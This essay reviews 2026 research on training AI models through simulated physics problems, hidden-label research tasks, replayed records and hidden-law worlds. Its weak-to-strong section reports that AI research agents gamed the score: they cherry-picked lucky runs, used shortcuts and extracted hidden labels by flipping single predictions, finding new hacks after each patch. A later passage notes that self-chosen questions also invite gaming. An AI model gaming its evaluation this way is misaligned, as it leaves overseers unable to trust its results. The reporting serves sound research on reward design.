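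Training in a simulator has improved performance on real physics problems. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Sim2Reason. A program assembles a random scene from parts such as pulleys, blocks and slopes, and a simulator calculates how it moves. The program then turns the scene into a written question, such as how fast a certain block is moving after three seconds. The policy gets a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

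The researchers trained several Qwen models on up to about 6,400 such questions and no real exam problems. They then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
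| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

Each gain is only three to six more problems, but models of every size improved. On mechanics questions from JEEBench, which uses an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 52.3%.

Removing questions with shortcuts raised the smallest model's score on the Olympiad problems from 7.1% to 13.2%. When a block slides down a movable wedge, for example, a model might treat the two as a single object and still get the right number. To find such questions, Prabhudesai and colleagues simulated each scene again with parts removed or glued together. If the answer stayed the same, they discarded the question. This eliminated about 15% of the questions.

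Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation here. When the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model to copy 200,000 solutions by stronger models, its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%.

Some of the benefit probably comes from general practice at solving problems. Training the smallest model on real maths problems, without a physics simulator, raised its Olympiad score to 10.0%. This gain was more than half as large as Sim2Reason's, although the simulator questions clearly helped more.

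In Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026), one of the researchers compares the method to how scientists learn by observing the world. The comparison is generous, because the policy reads a description of a scene and calculates an answer using ordinary mechanics. It never chooses an experiment, and the laws aren't hidden. So Sim2Reason is good evidence that skill at solving physics problems carries over from a simulator to an exam, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn to do research this way.

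### Real research with hidden labels

A research problem can also have a hidden answer without being set in an invented world. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is again the measure of success, and a score of 1 means the strong model does as well as it would if trained on the true labels.

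The researchers built three testbeds, in which a model has to judge chat answers, maths solutions or computer programs. Nine agents worked in parallel, invented and tested training methods, and shared their findings. The researchers kept the true labels on a remote server instead of the agents' computers. Whenever an agent submitted predictions, the server returned only the PGR.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat testbed and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison between human and AI researchers is not quite even, because the two people tuned known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they could select whatever happened to work on the test data.

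They found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the maths testbed, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- On the coding testbed, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.
- They trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They extracted hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time. If the PGR rose when an agent switched its verdict on a single example, the new verdict was correct.

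None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Hiding the labels didn't fully protect them, because the score leaked information. The agents weren't in training, but a policy trained on the same score would have been rewarded for each of these hacks.

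The researchers then tried two of the ideas on data the agents hadn't worked on. The best method from the chat testbed worked on both maths and coding, and the other worked only on maths. The researchers also tested one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think they may not have drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models.

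### Replaying recorded data

Developers can also hide the later part of a real record and ask the policy to work through the earlier part. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes a start-up that sells environments in which readings from a wind farm, a bioreactor or someone's phone arrive over time while the agent works. The reward depends on what actually happened. The start-up reports that training an open model this way raised the share of unseen tasks it solved completely from 25.6% to 39.5%, but nobody has independently verified this result.

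Real records contain faults and gaps that a designer might not think to invent. But like the logs of deployed agents, they show only the results of actions that someone took. If an operator cooled a bioreactor at noon and the cells survived, the designer can use the record to score a prediction that they would survive, but not to score an agent that would have added nutrients instead. Replayed records are therefore better suited to forecasting and diagnosis than to choosing interventions.

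*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the steps of an analysis as well. It turns real datasets into tasks with a hidden map of the evidence that supports the right conclusion, and the policy gets credit for each action that produces evidence a program can check. The policy does well on tests of data analysis, but someone else has still chosen the hypothesis and collected the data.

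A developer can estimate what an untried action would have led to by training another model to predict the results of experiments. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), such a model replaces most of the experiments an AI research agent would otherwise run in training, and a small number of real runs corrects its errors. The researchers report that this cut the computation needed for training to between a quarter and a third of the usual amount, with results at least as good. The method works because they can keep running real experiments, which take much longer with cells or patients than with computer programs.

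### Does skill at inquiry transfer?

People who expect transfer argue that every investigation needs some of the same skills. A chemist and a physicist both have to choose informative experiments, update their beliefs and notice when an assumption fails. Towell points out that physics students also start with frictionless surfaces. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, shash42 goes further and proposes research as the successor to internet text for general training, because research demands long-term planning, curiosity and learning from few examples.

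The usual objection is that designed worlds are too clean. Towell, who takes both sides seriously, calls this training on "science in heaven", where instruments never drift and no data are missing. A policy might learn to treat every odd reading as a sign of a new law, though the usual cause in a real laboratory is a dirty sample. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are small and have no instrument faults beyond random noise. They think reinforcement learning could improve scores in DiscoverPhysics but warn that higher scores wouldn't show that a model had become better at scientific discovery in general.

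Several groups have now tested parts of this dispute. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on grid puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. On new puzzles with different rules, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, on a scale where 100 means solving the first five levels about as efficiently as people. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of discovery. The transfer is real but small. The model did the new puzzles without reasoning in writing first, and the untrained version scored 6.4 on them when allowed to. A 9-billion-parameter model didn't improve at all.

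Lorup got a much larger gain on tasks closer to the training. A 9-billion-parameter model learned to investigate simulated laboratory results, and its success rate on new worlds of the same kind rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. This was a single training run, reported by the developer of the worlds. On the main Openhagen suite, a simpler method that trains a model on its own successful attempts raised the success rate only from 9.0% to 14.8%, and part of that gain came from the model formatting its actions better.

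An agent can also succeed in a simulated world because it knows a particular mechanism. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents that already had a correct program for one world solved a related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In a control world without the shared mechanism, the program hardly helped (2 of 42 compared with 1 of 64). The agents carried over knowledge of the mechanism, which will be useful in reality only if the real mechanism resembles the simulated one.

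Some skills learned in simulated worlds carry over to real material. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents on questions about fictional people, and the agents got better at finding real information. Imitation can also help. In *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, Cai and Behl trained small models on GPT-5's attempts at computer-generated machine learning tasks, which improved the models' scores on a separate test of machine learning work by 9% and 12%.

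There is decent evidence that training in simulations improves problem-solving and search, and some evidence that it improves the discovery of hidden rules. All these tests used tasks with checkable answers. None of them checked whether a trained model choosing experiments in a physical laboratory would learn more than the untrained version.

### Choosing the question

In most hidden-law worlds, the designer tells the agent that there is a law to find. Researchers have to decide for themselves what is worth investigating, and a policy rewarded for finding the assigned law gets no practice at that.

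*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated room where they could move balls and boxes and build simple instruments. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differed from the real one, but the researchers only invited the models to explore. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its attempts, while the other 11 models never did both.

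In one scene, a constant force drives a red ball northward, but pushing or throwing any movable object switches the force off for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving unexpectedly, postponed its planned test, and worked out the cause of the movement. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and carried on with its plan.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about the scene, its success rate rose to 28.6%. So part of the difficulty was finding a question, but the model still failed most of the time when it had both a question and a clue. Each condition had only about 40 attempts, so some of the difference could be chance.

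Even this test doesn't measure whether a model can tell an important question from a trivial one, because the altered law is the only thing in the simulation worth discovering. A designer could build a world in which some laws explain much more than others, and base the reward on how many other results each discovery helps to predict. That would reward a preference for fundamental questions, but it would also build in the designer's view of what makes a question important. People who value a cure more than a theory might disagree with that view.

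Another argument is that control over exploration matters more than a checkable reward. Training reinforces what the policy did in its successful attempts. If someone else chose the question and the method, the policy only practices carrying out instructions. Similarly, a child who is assigned a science project learns how to do it but gets no feedback on her own choice of project. On this view, the reward can be noisy and incomplete, as it is for human scientists, because it only has to correct the policy's judgment about which directions are promising. The best remedy would then be to let models direct more of their own training, as early as possible.

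This is a plausible account of how people acquire taste, but nobody has tested it by training one copy of a model on questions it chose and another on questions it was given. The closest evidence is about performance, and it is mixed. Anthropic's automated researchers did better without a fixed workflow, but they also did better when people suggested a different starting direction for each one. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. Wen and colleagues conclude that it's debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity.

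A policy that chooses its own questions has another way to game its reward. If it is rewarded for confirmed predictions, it can keep predicting that dropped objects will fall. To prevent this, developers need some way to measure which results matter, and they were hoping the policy would learn to make that judgment.

The remaining view is that research can be judged only by time and real impact. Even shash42, who wants to train models on research, concedes that evidence of impact is late and noisy, and that most science can't be done in a simulation. Judges trained on citations try to predict impact early, but they also learn what is fashionable. A fairer test would be to have a model choose projects before and after training in simulated worlds, carry out both sets, and have people assess the results a few years later without knowing which set is which. A laboratory could start now with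 machine learning experiments that take a week.
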